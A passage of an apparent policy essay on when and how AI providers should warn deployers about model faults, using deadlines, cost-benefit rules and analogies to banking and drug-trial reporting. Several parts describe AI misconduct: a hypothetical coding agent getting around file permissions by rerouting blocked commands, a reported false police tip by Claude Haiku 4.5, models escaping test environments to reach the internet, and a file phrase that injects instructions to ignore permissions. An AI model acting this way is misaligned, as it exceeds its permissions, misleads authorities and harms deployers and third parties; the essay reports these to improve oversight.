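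Quick responses by firms may partly explain why the damage was limited, as the supervisors suggest, but the thresholds are also easy to meet. A three-hour outage at a payment service with customers in two countries can qualify without doing much harm, and 10% of a small firm's clients may be only a few dozen people. Even exact figures could be interpreted differently, and one firm's differing use of the criteria over a long period inflated the total for its whole sector.

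The most useful part of DORA for AI is probably its rule on recurring incidents. A firm must treat minor incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Because the cause need only be apparent, the firm does not have to wait for a confirmed diagnosis. All but the smallest firms must check for such groups of incidents every month.

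DORA groups incidents within a single firm. An AI model provider would have to group them across its customers, as with the forty complaints about the coding agent.

DORA also requires a firm to inform clients of a major incident without undue delay if it affects their financial interests, and to describe what the firm has done to limit the harm (Springlex, 2022). The duty therefore depends partly on the client's own exposure, but the incident must first be major for the firm as a whole. If a coding agent ruined one small customer, the incident might not meet that condition.

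### A decision rule

None of these thresholds considers what the recipient could do with the news. For notification, a better rule is to notify a deployer when the loss its response would avoid exceeds the cost of handling the notice. Let *n* be the expected number of harmful events per month at that deployer, *T* the number of months until a fix, *r* the share of the loss that notice prevents, *L* the loss per event and *c* the cost of handling the notice. The provider should send the notice when

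*n* × *T* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the coding agent causes 0.1 harmful events a month at each deployer, a fix will take two months, and notice prevents 60% of the loss. Handling a notice costs $1,000, mostly for an engineer to check permissions and search logs. Multiplying 0.1 by 2 and 0.6 gives 0.12, so notice saves, on average, 12 cents for every dollar an event would cost.

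- The web studio would lose $5,000 per event, because the agent can edit only drafts. Notice saves it $600, which is less than the $1,000 it costs to handle.
- The payments firm would lose $200,000 per event, because the agent can write to live systems. Notice saves it $24,000.

The break-even loss is about $8,300 per event. The rule leaves out the revenue the provider may lose when deployers restrict the agent, because that loss is the main reason a provider would stay silent without a duty.

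The figures above apply when the provider is certain that the fault exists. If it is only *p* per cent sure, the expected saving is *p* per cent of those figures. The next table shows how sure the provider must be before a notice is worth sending.

| Loss per event | Minimum certainty |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | Not worth sending even if certain |
| $10,000 | 83% |
| $50,000 | 17% |
| $200,000 | 4% |
| $2 million | 0.4% |

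A rule should require less certainty when the possible harm is greater, so no single threshold suits every deployer. A provider that waited until it was 80% sure would notify the payments firm far too late. DORA's rules on cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident also require too much certainty. Firms may report such threats voluntarily, but a threat counts as significant only if it has a "high probability" of materialising as well as potentially serious effects.

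The 4% figure assumes that responding costs nothing beyond the $1,000. If the payments firm had to switch off the agent and do its work by hand for two months, at a cost of $8,000, the provider would need to be about 38% sure. An early, uncertain notice is therefore most useful when the deployer can take a cheap precaution, such as having an employee approve each change to live systems.

### Rare catastrophes

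The rule works less well when a loss is enormous but very unlikely. Suppose an event would cost the payments firm $50 million and happens once in 10,000 months of use by a deployer. Notice would save the firm $6,000 on average, so the provider should send it. If the event happens once in a million months, notice would save only $60 on average, and the provider would not send one under the rule.

A provider can hardly tell these two cases apart. A standard statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in *N* independent trials, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/*N*. To rule out a rate of one event per 10,000 months of use, the provider would need about 30,000 months of use without an event. With 3,000 deployers, this would take ten months and would work only if the provider heard about every event.

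Tests don't easily supply the missing incident rates. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents acting against real systems or people without permission. The total is worrying, but it can't be converted into a monthly rate for a web studio, because capability tests push agents much harder than a web studio would.

For the worst harms, it seems better to drop the estimate of frequency. A law could require providers to notify a deployer whenever they have credible evidence that a fault, given how that deployer uses the model, could kill or seriously injure someone or bankrupt the deployer. The severity threshold should be far lower than SB 53's, because a hospital would want to know about a fault that might kill one patient.

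For lesser harms, lawmakers could use the rule to set fixed thresholds in advance, for example by requiring notice to every deployer whose agent can write to live systems. If providers did the calculation for each incident, they could choose too many of the figures in their own favour.

### Losses that fall on others

A deployer doesn't always bear the losses that a faulty model causes. Suppose the payments firm's contracts leave its merchants with $195,000 of the $200,000 loss and the firm with $5,000. Notice would then save the firm only $600, the same as for the web studio, but it would prevent $24,000 of harm in total. The rule should therefore count everyone's losses, including those of third parties such as merchants, patients and job applicants.

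A firm that bears so little of the loss may not bother to respond, but the 60% reduction assumes that it does. If the firm ignores the notice, *r* falls to zero and the notice achieves nothing, however great the danger to the merchants. In such cases the deployer may need a duty of its own, such as the AI Act's requirement to stop using a high-risk system that may endanger people. Alternatively, the provider could restrict the agent and let deployers lift the restriction after checking their systems.

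### When the provider doesn't know who is exposed

A provider often doesn't know what its customers do with a model. Hacker and Holweg point out in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the same model carries very different risks when it writes a humorous birthday poem and when it gives mental health advice.

The example suggests that a provider in doubt should send the notice. An unnecessary notice costs the web studio $400, while failing to notify the payments firm costs $23,000. If the provider does not know which type of customer it has, notice is worthwhile if there is at least a 1.7% chance that the customer's agent can write to live systems.

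Suppose 300 of the 3,000 deployers resemble the payments firm and the rest resemble the web studio. By the same arithmetic, notifying only the 300 would produce a net benefit of $6.9 million, and notifying everyone would produce $5.8 million. Targeting is better, but notifying everyone comes much closer to that result than notifying no one. These figures cover a single notice, and the benefits would be smaller if customers received so many notices that they stopped reading them.

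Deployers could help providers target notices by registering how they use the model. When the payments firm signed up, it could state that its agent writes to live systems, handles other people's money and acts without human approval. The provider would then have to notify the firm of any fault that affected those uses. A provider that relied on false or outdated information from a deployer's registration would not be breaking the law.

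Registers go out of date, though. A studio that first uses a model to edit drafts may be using it to run a client's online shop a year later, without having updated its entry. Some businesses may also not want to share their plans with a provider that could become a competitor.

Choosing an alert level would reveal less. A deployer could ask to hear about every confirmed fault, only about serious ones, or also about unconfirmed suspicions. The deployer could base this choice on how much work a notice creates for it, which the provider can't know. A firm with a security team on duty all night can handle far more notices than a two-person studio.

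A deployer free to choose its level of notice would consider its own losses and not those of its customers. Deployers should therefore not be able to turn off notices about death, serious injury or large losses to others. The default also matters, because many businesses will never change it. Providers would have a commercial reason to set it low, so the law should probably start every deployer on a fairly high level and let it choose a lower one.

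### Deployers behind a cloud platform

The hospital group bought the coding agent through a cloud platform, so the provider has no contact address for the group. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for the financial sector, offers a partial precedent. Failures at outside companies caused 29% of the major incidents in 2025, and the European Supervisory Authorities note that one failure at a large supplier can lead to dozens of reports from the financial firms it serves. Under certain conditions, the supplier may instead submit one combined report for all of them. The EU also has a register of financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers, which helps supervisors see which firms depend on which suppliers.

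These reports go to regulators, but a warning to deployers could also combine a single message with a list of who depends on the supplier. A cloud platform already has most of that list because it bills its customers for the models they use. The provider could send the platform one notice, and the platform could forward it to every account that had used the affected version. The platform would not need to tell the provider who its customers are.

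The platform should forward the notice promptly and unchanged, without first deciding whether it matters. The platform may know no more than the provider about what the hospitals let the agent do, and it earns less if they stop using the agent. If the hospital group stands to lose as much as the payments firm, a platform that takes one of the two months to forward the notice halves the notice's value, from $24,000 to $12,000.

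A law would have to say who is responsible if the notice never arrives. It could hold the provider responsible until the platform confirms receipt, and the platform from then on. Software companies that build the agent into their own products would have the same duty towards their business customers. Otherwise, a warning could reach the platform and the software company but not the business that needed it.

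### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A business can then run the model on its own computers without the developer knowing. The developer also can't repair downloaded copies, so a fault may last until each user replaces the model. This makes notice more valuable. If the web studio would otherwise run a faulty open model for a year instead of two months, notice would save it $3,600 instead of $600, and so be worth the $1,000 it costs to handle.

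No developer can promise to reach every user of an open model, so a duty could require only reasonable efforts. Companies that host open models for a fee know who their customers are and could forward notices to them, as a cloud platform would. For everyone else, the developer could post a warning on the download page and offer an email list to people who download the model. It could also publish the warning in a format that the program running the model could check automatically.

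Pesticides present a similar difficulty because they can harm people far from the original buyer. Wei and Heim describe how the United States collects information about pesticides through farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies. That information mostly goes to the authorities, but warnings about an open model could also go out through several channels at once.

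A public warning may also reach attackers. If outsiders could exploit the fault, the developer might tell the hosting companies a few days before publishing the warning, so that they can protect their customers.

Modified models are harder to trace. Businesses often train an open model further on their own data and pass on the result under a new name. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, mainly to help companies comply with the law. It could also show which models descend from a faulty one.

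A modified model does not necessarily have the original's fault, since further training can remove a tendency or strengthen it. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the original version so that people can test whether a bad output comes from the original or from a later change. A developer could also publish the test that revealed the fault so that the makers of modified versions can run it on their own models.

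They could run the same test on a distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. It may have learned the larger model's faults without containing any of its weights. If its makers never registered it, a public warning may be the only one they see.

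## When the clock starts and what each notice should say

How long a provider has to warn deployers depends on the length of the time limit and, often more, on when it starts.

### Four starting points

Existing notification deadlines run from different moments. Listed companies in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, according to the law firm Debevoise (2024). HIPAA's deadline runs from discovery. The GDPR's 72 hours run from awareness, which the European Data Protection Board equates with a reasonable degree of certainty. CIRCIA, an American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, sets a 72-hour deadline that will run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Breached.Company, but that duty has not yet taken effect.

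On the invented timeline below, a single 72-hour limit gives the coding agent's provider four different deadlines.

| Date | What happens | Clock that starts | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent gets past a block at the payments firm | Event | 5 March |
| 4 May | A support engineer notices that forty complaints look alike | First suspicion | 7 May |
| 1 June | A test reproduces the detour | Awareness | 4 June |
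| 20 July | Engineers trace the detour to a change in training | Likely cause | 23 July |

Suppose the agent corrupts the payments firm's ledger on 6 July. A notice on any of the first three deadlines would give the firm time to prevent this, but a notice on 23 July would come 17 days after the damage. The length of the limit matters much less than when the clock starts. A 30-day limit that starts at first suspicion would end on 3 June, a day before a 72-hour limit that starts at awareness.

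On the earlier figures, notice saves the payments firm about $12,000 a month until the provider fixes the fault. Moving the deadline from 7 May to 23 July would therefore cost the firm about $30,000, and the 300 deployers like it about $9 million in total.

A clock that runs from the event starts earliest, but the provider could not meet the deadline because nobody there knows about the detour in March. Such a clock might encourage closer monitoring, but it would also penalise careful providers for faults that nobody could have found in three days.

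If the clock starts only when the provider identifies a likely cause, it can start too late. The provider decides how many engineers investigate, so it controls its own deadline, and the cause of a model's behaviour may never become clear. Article 73 of the AI Act limits this problem by adding a maximum period that starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

Starting the clock when the provider becomes aware of an incident seems a sensible compromise, but outsiders usually have to take the provider's word for the date. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found signs that some firms misreport it. They tracked share sales by company insiders around 250 material cybersecurity incidents from 2010 to 2021. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before the firm's stated discovery date, then returned to normal. Extra sales preceded 24%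 of the incidents and averaged about $1 million. Similar firms that had never had an incident showed no comparable rise.

The suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe or the firm was under pressure to meet a deadline, and less common when the firm had strong internal controls or faced a high risk of lawsuits. Firms with these dates also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, as one would expect if they had used the extra days for repairs.

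Share sales are indirect evidence. Some managers may have sold because they suspected a breach that the firm had not yet confirmed. In that case, the firm reported the date honestly, but the clock started late. The result for a deployer is much the same, because people at the supplier knew something was wrong before the law required them to act.

First suspicion is probably the best starting point, provided the law ties it to something that can be checked in a record. The clock could start when an employee records that several complaints, alerts or test results may come from the same fault. A single strange complaint should not be enough, because a large provider would then have to start new clocks constantly. Providers might discourage employees from recording these suspicions, so the law would also need a rule like HIPAA's, which treats a company as knowing what it would have known with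 reasonable diligence.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

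ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and on 7 October told the police, who had known nothing about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached an investigator.

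The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that the city should know when such incidents affect its systems. The delay was actually 81 days, 72 before Anthropic discovered the tip and nine after.

None of the AI laws described earlier clearly set a deadline for telling the police, but limits from other rules show how much the starting point matters here. A 15-day limit from discovery would have ended on 13 October, and Anthropic would have met it comfortably. It would have missed a 72-hour limit from discovery by six days. A 60-day limit from the event would have ended on 16 September, before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

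A shorter deadline, counted from discovery, would not have resolved most of the police's complaint. Even a 24-hour deadline would have produced a notice on 29 September, 73 days after the tip. The larger problem was late detection. Anthropic had evidently kept a record of the tip, since it could quote it word for word. Under a reasonable-diligence rule, an authority could have asked why nobody found that record sooner.

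Nine days is also a long time for such a simple message. Anthropic had other agencies to notify and acknowledges that it agreed to withhold some details at the request of the organisations involved. But the police needed only the date, the website and the wording of the tip to find it and make sure nobody acted on it.

Customers who let the same model use websites also had reason to want this news. They presumably learned of it from Anthropic's public report on 9 October, 11 days after the discovery. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not bar it from submitting other forms. A business with a similar list of prohibitions could have added form submissions to it in a few minutes.

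### Time limits in AI rules

Few AI rules outside the United States and China set a time limit for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting such incidents in the EU and the 19 countries they studied, but only six state a definite period.

| Period | Provisions |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | Two guidelines from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team |
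| 72 hours | A Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts |
| Graduated by type of incident | Article 73 of the AI Act, and Article 75(1a), which applies the same periods to certain providers that report to the AI Office |
| Graduated, with later updates | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models |

The remaining 21 provisions mostly use words such as "promptly", leave the period to a later rule or don't address timing. Only three provisions combine a definite period with a consequence for missing it, and 19 of the 27 include no consequence. These figures cover reports to authorities, not notices to deployers.

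Korea's guidelines for financial firms start the clock unusually early. Under them, firms should report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a risk to the financial system has occurred or may occur. A firm that followed the guidelines would report before any harm and without first judging how serious the incident was. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty.

Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty without a stated period. A processor that waited a year to tell its customer about a data breach would plainly have failed to notify it "without undue delay". Ordinary cases are less clear. Yahng (2025), in *Avoiding the Siren Call of the Clock*, observes that American courts have yet to examine properly what "unreasonable delay" means in state breach laws. A provider that took three weeks to warn its customers could therefore argue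 that three weeks was reasonable, and the customers would have little case law to cite against it.

A fixed deadline doesn't ensure that incidents are reported on time. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026) describes late reporting as a systemic problem despite the GDPR's 72-hour deadline and the 24-hour early warning required by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. Kesari's estimate for fixed deadlines in American breach laws also doesn't show which starting point for the clock works best.

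### Speed and accuracy

The main objection to short deadlines is that they produce bad notices. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if a company must find the root cause or assess the full impact before the deadline, it will either send an unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden. Debevoise likewise advises companies to be cautious about disclosing early in an investigation.

Anthropic's handling of its models' break-ins gives this objection some support. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found that the search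 had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then ran the much larger search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The July account was therefore incomplete but not wrong about the incidents it described. If Anthropic had waited for the larger search to finish before publishing it, the public would have learned 41 days later about three incidents that the company already understood well enough to describe.

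A false alarm often costs less than waiting. Suppose that on 4 May the provider is unsure whether the coding agent has a fault and could settle the question with another month of tests. If the fault is real, waiting costs the payments firm $12,000. If there is no fault, an immediate notice wastes the $1,000 the firm spends on checking. Notifying at once is better on average if the probability of a fault is at least 8%. This threshold is twice the 4% calculated earlier because here the provider can wait and learn more, but it is still far below the certainty a finished analysis would bring.

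This holds only if the firm can protect itself cheaply, so in the first notice the provider should recommend the cheapest effective precaution and say how confident it is.

### Staged notice

The best answer to the Forum's objection is to require several notices from the provider, with an explanation only in the later ones. The EU's Code of Practice already does this for reports to the AI Office. As act legal explains, a provider's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authority. The provider reports what it knows, records what is missing, and can add the root cause and any related patterns later.

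Deployers need different information than regulators do. The AI Office can use a list of victims to judge how serious an incident is, while a payments firm using the model mainly needs to know which version to distrust and what to switch off. The table lists the suggested minimum contents of a notice to deployers. The time limits are also proposals, and no AI law currently requires these notices.

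| Notice | When | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Within 72 hours of first suspicion | Affected versions, or a statement that the provider does not know them; what the model did; first and latest known dates; interim steps; what to look for in logs; how sure the provider is; date of the next update |
| Update | Weekly, and at once if the advice changes | Likely cause, or progress towards finding it; conditions in which the fault appears and how often; other versions affected; corrections to earlier notices |
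| Final account | Within 30 days of the fix | What the provider changed and in which version; how it tested the change, with results; any remaining risk; which interim steps deployers can lift; when the provider first had evidence of the fault |

The first warning about the coding agent could be short: "Version 4.2 may get around file permissions. Forty customers have reported this since 2 March. Remove its write access to live systems and search your logs for blocked commands that the agent retried through another program. The cause is unknown, and version 4.1 may have the same fault. We will send the next update on 14 May." An engineer at the payments firm could act on this within minutes. The web studio would probably find a plain sentence about changing the agent's access settings more useful than advice about logs.

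The warning should also say what the provider has searched and what it has not. A customer that reads only "three incidents found" may assume that there are no others, and might relax its precautions even though the search never covered its own kind of use. Wording such as "three found in 141,000 transcripts, with other tests not yet searched" makes clear that there may be more.

Providers need to send updates more often than every four weeks, the interval in the Code, because a deployer may be doing the agent's work by hand in the meantime. If the provider learns after five days that the fault affects only one programming language and tells deployers, most of them could restore the agent's access straight away. An update that only confirms the investigation is continuing is less valuable, and the provider could post it on a status page instead of emailing everyone.

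Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* covers some of what a final account should contain. Anthropic built an automated classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests of unreleased models. In those that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it was not supposed to reach. It did find faulty settings that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

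A deployer deciding whether to restore an agent's access would also want to know how well the fix works. If the agent originally made a detour in one session out of 100,000, 300 clean test sessions are almost no evidence of a fix, because the old version would very probably have passed too. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the provider would need about 300,000 sessions without a detour just to show that the rate had fallen below the original one. Far fewer would be enough if it had found a task that made the old version misbehave every time. The final account should give the number of test sessions, describe the tasks and report how the old version did on them.

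Two smaller features of the Code are also worth copying. Providers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest, which would spare deployers a separate series of notices each time the same fault occurs. Providers must also keep their records for at least five years, so an investigator could later check when the clock should have started. According to act legal, the Commission's template has no clear field showing whether a report is the first, an intermediate or the final one. That omission is worth correcting, because a deployer with several suppliers would need that label and a reference number to tell an update from a new fault.

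### When delay is justified

A provider can have good reason to hold back a notice if attackers could use it before a fix exists. Suppose a phrase in a file makes the coding agent ignore permissions. Anyone who learned the phrase could hide it in a document and wait for a customer's agent to read it. The provider should expect a notice sent to 3,000 recipients to leak.

The Center for Cybersecurity Law and Policy, a non-profit group, raised a similar concern about the American four-day rule. It argued that four days may not be enough to repair an intrusion and that disclosing it so soon creates security risks for the company (Mitchell, 2023, *Leading cyber group warns of 'security risks'*). However, that rule requires public disclosure, while a provider can warn its customers privately and leave out the details.

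For most alignment-relevant incidents, the argument for delaying notice is weak. The coding agent's ordinary detours happen without an attacker, so keeping them secret protects nobody. Even when an attacker could exploit the fault, deployers can often protect themselves without knowing how it works. An attacker would learn very little from "Remove write access to live systems until further notice," so the provider could send that instruction at once and describe the phrase only after fixing the agent.

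Delaying the whole warning makes sense only if the precaution itself would reveal the weakness, or if deployers have no useful precaution to take. Even then, the delay should be short. Suppose a warning would create a 5% chance of an attack that costs customers $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. Suppose also that the 300 most exposed deployers together lose about $120,000 for every day without notice. After a little over four days, the delay would cost more than the expected loss from the attack.

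Providers should not decide alone whether to delay a notice, because a delay that keeps information from attackers also protects the provider's sales. Existing laws give this decision to public officials. Under the American four-day rule, a company may delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. California's breach law lets a law enforcement agency ask for a delay if notice would impede a criminal investigation.

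For AI models, the authority that receives incident reports, such as the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services, could decide whether a provider may delay a warning. The provider would explain in writing which attack it feared, why leaving technical details out of the warning would not be enough to prevent it, and when it expected a fix. If the authority had not agreed within 24 hours, the provider would have to send the warning without the details. An approved delay could last a week and be renewed once. It would end early if the attack method became public or someone began to use it, because others would then know the method while deployers had not been warned.

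## Whether notification duties produce defensive over-reporting

An early deadline, a low threshold and a heavy penalty for failing to report all encourage a provider to send a notice when in doubt. This can lead to defensive over-reporting, in which a provider tries to avoid blame by sending notices that are of little use to deployers. Drug companies seem to have done something similar for years, and banks probably have too. In 2026 the problem in AI is too few reports, but a badly designed duty could produce many trivial notices and still leave serious incidents hidden.

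### Usefulness, not volume

The number of notices is a poor measure of over-reporting. Handling 400 notices in a year would keep a payments firm busy, but they would all be useful if the firm could act on them, whereas a single notice about a version it has never run would waste its time. A warning can also be useful even if it turns out to be false. On the earlier figures, a warning is worth the firm's attention if the fault has at least a 4% chance of being real, so most of the warnings it should receive could turn out to be wrong.

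To see where the waste begins, suppose a provider's staff record 1,000 unusual events in a year, and 20 of them matter to the payments firm. A careful provider investigates the events and sends notices about those that look important. A defensive provider sends a notice about every event it isn't sure is harmless. As before, each notice costs the firm $1,000 to handle, and a notice about an event that matters saves it $24,000.

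| | Careful provider | Defensive provider |
|---|---|---|
| Notices about the 20 events that matter | 18 | 20 |
| Notices about the other 980 | 49 | 392 |
| Total notices | 67 | 412 |
| Share that matter | 27% | 5% |
| Firm's saving after handling costs | $365,000 | $68,000 |

The defensive provider's 345 extra notices cost the firm $345,000 and save it only $48,000, because just two of them matter. This loss is easy to miss because 5% of all the provider's notices matter, which is still above the break-even point of 4%.

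The firm would probably lose more than this, because few businesses would read all 412 notices. If its engineers had time to read only 67, chosen at random, they would find about three of the 20 that matter. A firm with four such suppliers would get six or seven notices every working day.

### The crying wolf model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explained how penalties can lead to this result. He studied banks, which must tell the authorities about transactions that may be money laundering. His model has four steps:

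1. The bank decides whether to pay for a check on a transaction. The check gives it a sign, which may be wrong, of whether the transaction is criminal.
2. The bank decides whether to report. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the authority sees only that the bank has or has not reported.
3. The authority decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the authority uncovers money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It imposes no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

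The bank doesn't check if the fine is low. With a moderate fine, it checks and reports only what looks suspicious. If the fine is high, it reports everything, so its reports don't help identify suspicious cases. If the AI provider in the example sent notices about all 1,000 events, each notice would have a 2% chance of mattering, the same as an event picked at random.

In the model, prosecutions then fall back to where they would be without any fines. Society is worse off, because banks still pay for checks and paperwork. Takáts writes in the version published in 2011 that "more reports can mean less information". He calls the rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates increase.

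The same logic applies to an AI provider. Suppose sending a notice costs it $10,000, and it has a 10% chance of paying a penalty if it ignores an event that proves important. It will send a notice when the expected penalty exceeds $10,000.

| Penalty | Lowest chance of mattering at which the provider sends a notice |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% |
| $2.5 million | 4% |
| $20 million | 0.5% |
| $90 million | 0.1% |

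The payments firm would want the penalty in the second row. With a smaller penalty it would miss some useful warnings, and with a larger one it would receive warnings not worth reading.

Sometimes no fine works, because one high enough to make the bank check transactions also makes it report them all. Let *m* be the cost of checking a transaction, *c* the cost of reporting it, *α* the share of transactions that are criminal and *δ* the chance that a check classifies a transaction correctly. A suitable fine exists only if

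*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − *α*)(2*δ* − 1)/(1 − *δ*)

If 2% of events matter and checks are right 90% of the time, fines can produce careful notices only if a check costs at most 7.84 times as much as a notice. That limit is a problem for AI providers because investigating a model's behaviour is expensive and sending an email is cheap. If a check cost $100,000 and a notice $10,000, no fine would work. Takáts's solution is to charge for each notice. In this example, a fee of $3,000 would be just enough for a suitable fine to work.

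The bank-reporting model is probably too pessimistic about AI notices in one respect. In the model, a bank can only report or not report, whereas an AI provider can tell deployers how sure it is, which versions have the fault and when the fault appears. A deployer could then ignore the weakest warnings, as long as the provider described them honestly.

### Banks

American figures fit the model fairly well. Takáts reports that fines and restitution for money laundering increased sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects banks' reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount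 of laundering were stable.

FinCEN itself complained in 2005 about what it called defensive filing. It was concerned that institutions had come to believe they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

FinCEN's complaint is better evidence of defensive reporting than the prosecution figures are. Prosecutions began to fall about three years before FinCEN imposed its first fines, and investigators may have turned to other work after the attacks of September 2001. The figures also count only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they would omit a drug dealer convicted of a more serious offence with the help of a bank's report.

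Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can also produce useful reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the number and quality of banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

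Inspections may work better than higher fines because an inspector can read a bank's files. In Takáts's model, nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew, so its only protection is to report everything. An AI provider that could show an auditor why it had dismissed an event would have less reason to send a notice about it.

### Drug trials

Drug trials provide the best measurements of over-reporting and the closest comparison with notifying AI deployers. A company testing a new drug must quickly report certain serious side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the doctors conducting the trial. Like a deployer, a doctor can act on the warning, for example by examining patients or stopping the drug.

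The FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or almost 50 a day. When FDA staff examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015, they found that only 22 were informative. The other 86% were uninformative or did not meet the criteria for submission, according to RAPS's *Drug safety reports still uninformative*. Given the sample size, the true share of informative reports was probably between 9% and 20%, which is higher than the defensive provider's 5% but lower than the careful provider's 27%.

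The FDA tried to reduce uninformative safety reports by issuing a new rule in 2010 and two guidance documents to clarify what companies should report, but the number of reports per drug seems to have risen slightly after the rule. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA on the Final IND Safety Reporting* (2022), an interviewer asked FDA officials why so many uninformative reports still reached the agency, doctors and ethics boards. Robert Temple, one of the officials, was sure that "anxiety over not reporting something" was part of the reason, though not the main one.

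Not all useless reports are defensive. Some companies may find it hard to tell whether a drug caused a side effect. If an elderly cancer patient has a heart attack, the drug, the disease or the patient's age could be responsible, and a single case can't show which. Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* reports that Dr Chuk, an FDA reviewer, called for consistent thresholds for judging causes. The FDA's rules also require companies to assess cases together as well as one at a time, and the agency has since revised its advice on how to do so, according to OncoDaily's *FDA Final Guidances on Clinical Trial Safety Reporting*.

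AI providers would face the same difficulty if they had to decide why a model misbehaved before sending a notice. This is another argument for a list of recordable events. For vaguer faults, such as flattery, the FDA's practice of assessing cases together resembles Gomez and colleagues' proposal to monitor the normal rate and report changes from it.

### Data breaches and the Digital Omnibus

The evidence of over-reporting under the GDPR is weaker. In September 2018, less than four months after the law took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained that some organisations were "over-reporting". According to Pinsent Masons' *ICO warns over reporting data breaches*, they did so to be transparent, to manage what they saw as a risk, or because they thought they had to report everything.

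The ICO's breach line was receiving around 500 calls a week. In about a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to ICO staff that it did not need to report, according to Wiggin's *Information Commissioner's Office gives first "ready reckoner" of data breach reporting*. This figure covers calls rather than reports, and it suggests that organisations were unsure of the threshold but that a short conversation could stop an unnecessary report. The ICO expected the problem to shrink as organisations became familiar with the law.

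Today an organisation must report a breach unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people, so it must report if it cannot tell how risky the breach is. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would raise the threshold to "high risk", and under the proposed wording an organisation that is unsure of the risk might not have to report (LexBlog, 2025).

The Commission also proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The EU's data protection authorities supported this too, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026). A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expected the extra day to make little difference, because first reports are brief and the details follow later.

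Member states were less keen on the longer deadline. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May 2026, kept the higher threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline. Organisations would still have to record every breach. The European Data Protection Board would publish a standard reporting form and lists of circumstances that do and do not usually create a high risk, and review them at least every three years.

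White reports that governments, in the position they agreed in October 2026, also rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU portal for incident reports and proposed one entry point in each country instead. A company with incidents in several countries might therefore still have to use several portals.

The change would reduce reporting to regulators, but the May text did not alter the processor's duty to tell its customer about every personal data breach. The same approach seems sensible for AI.

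It is uncertain whether fewer reports to regulators would make anyone safer, because Kesari's result on low-risk breaches rests on too few states.

### Securities filings

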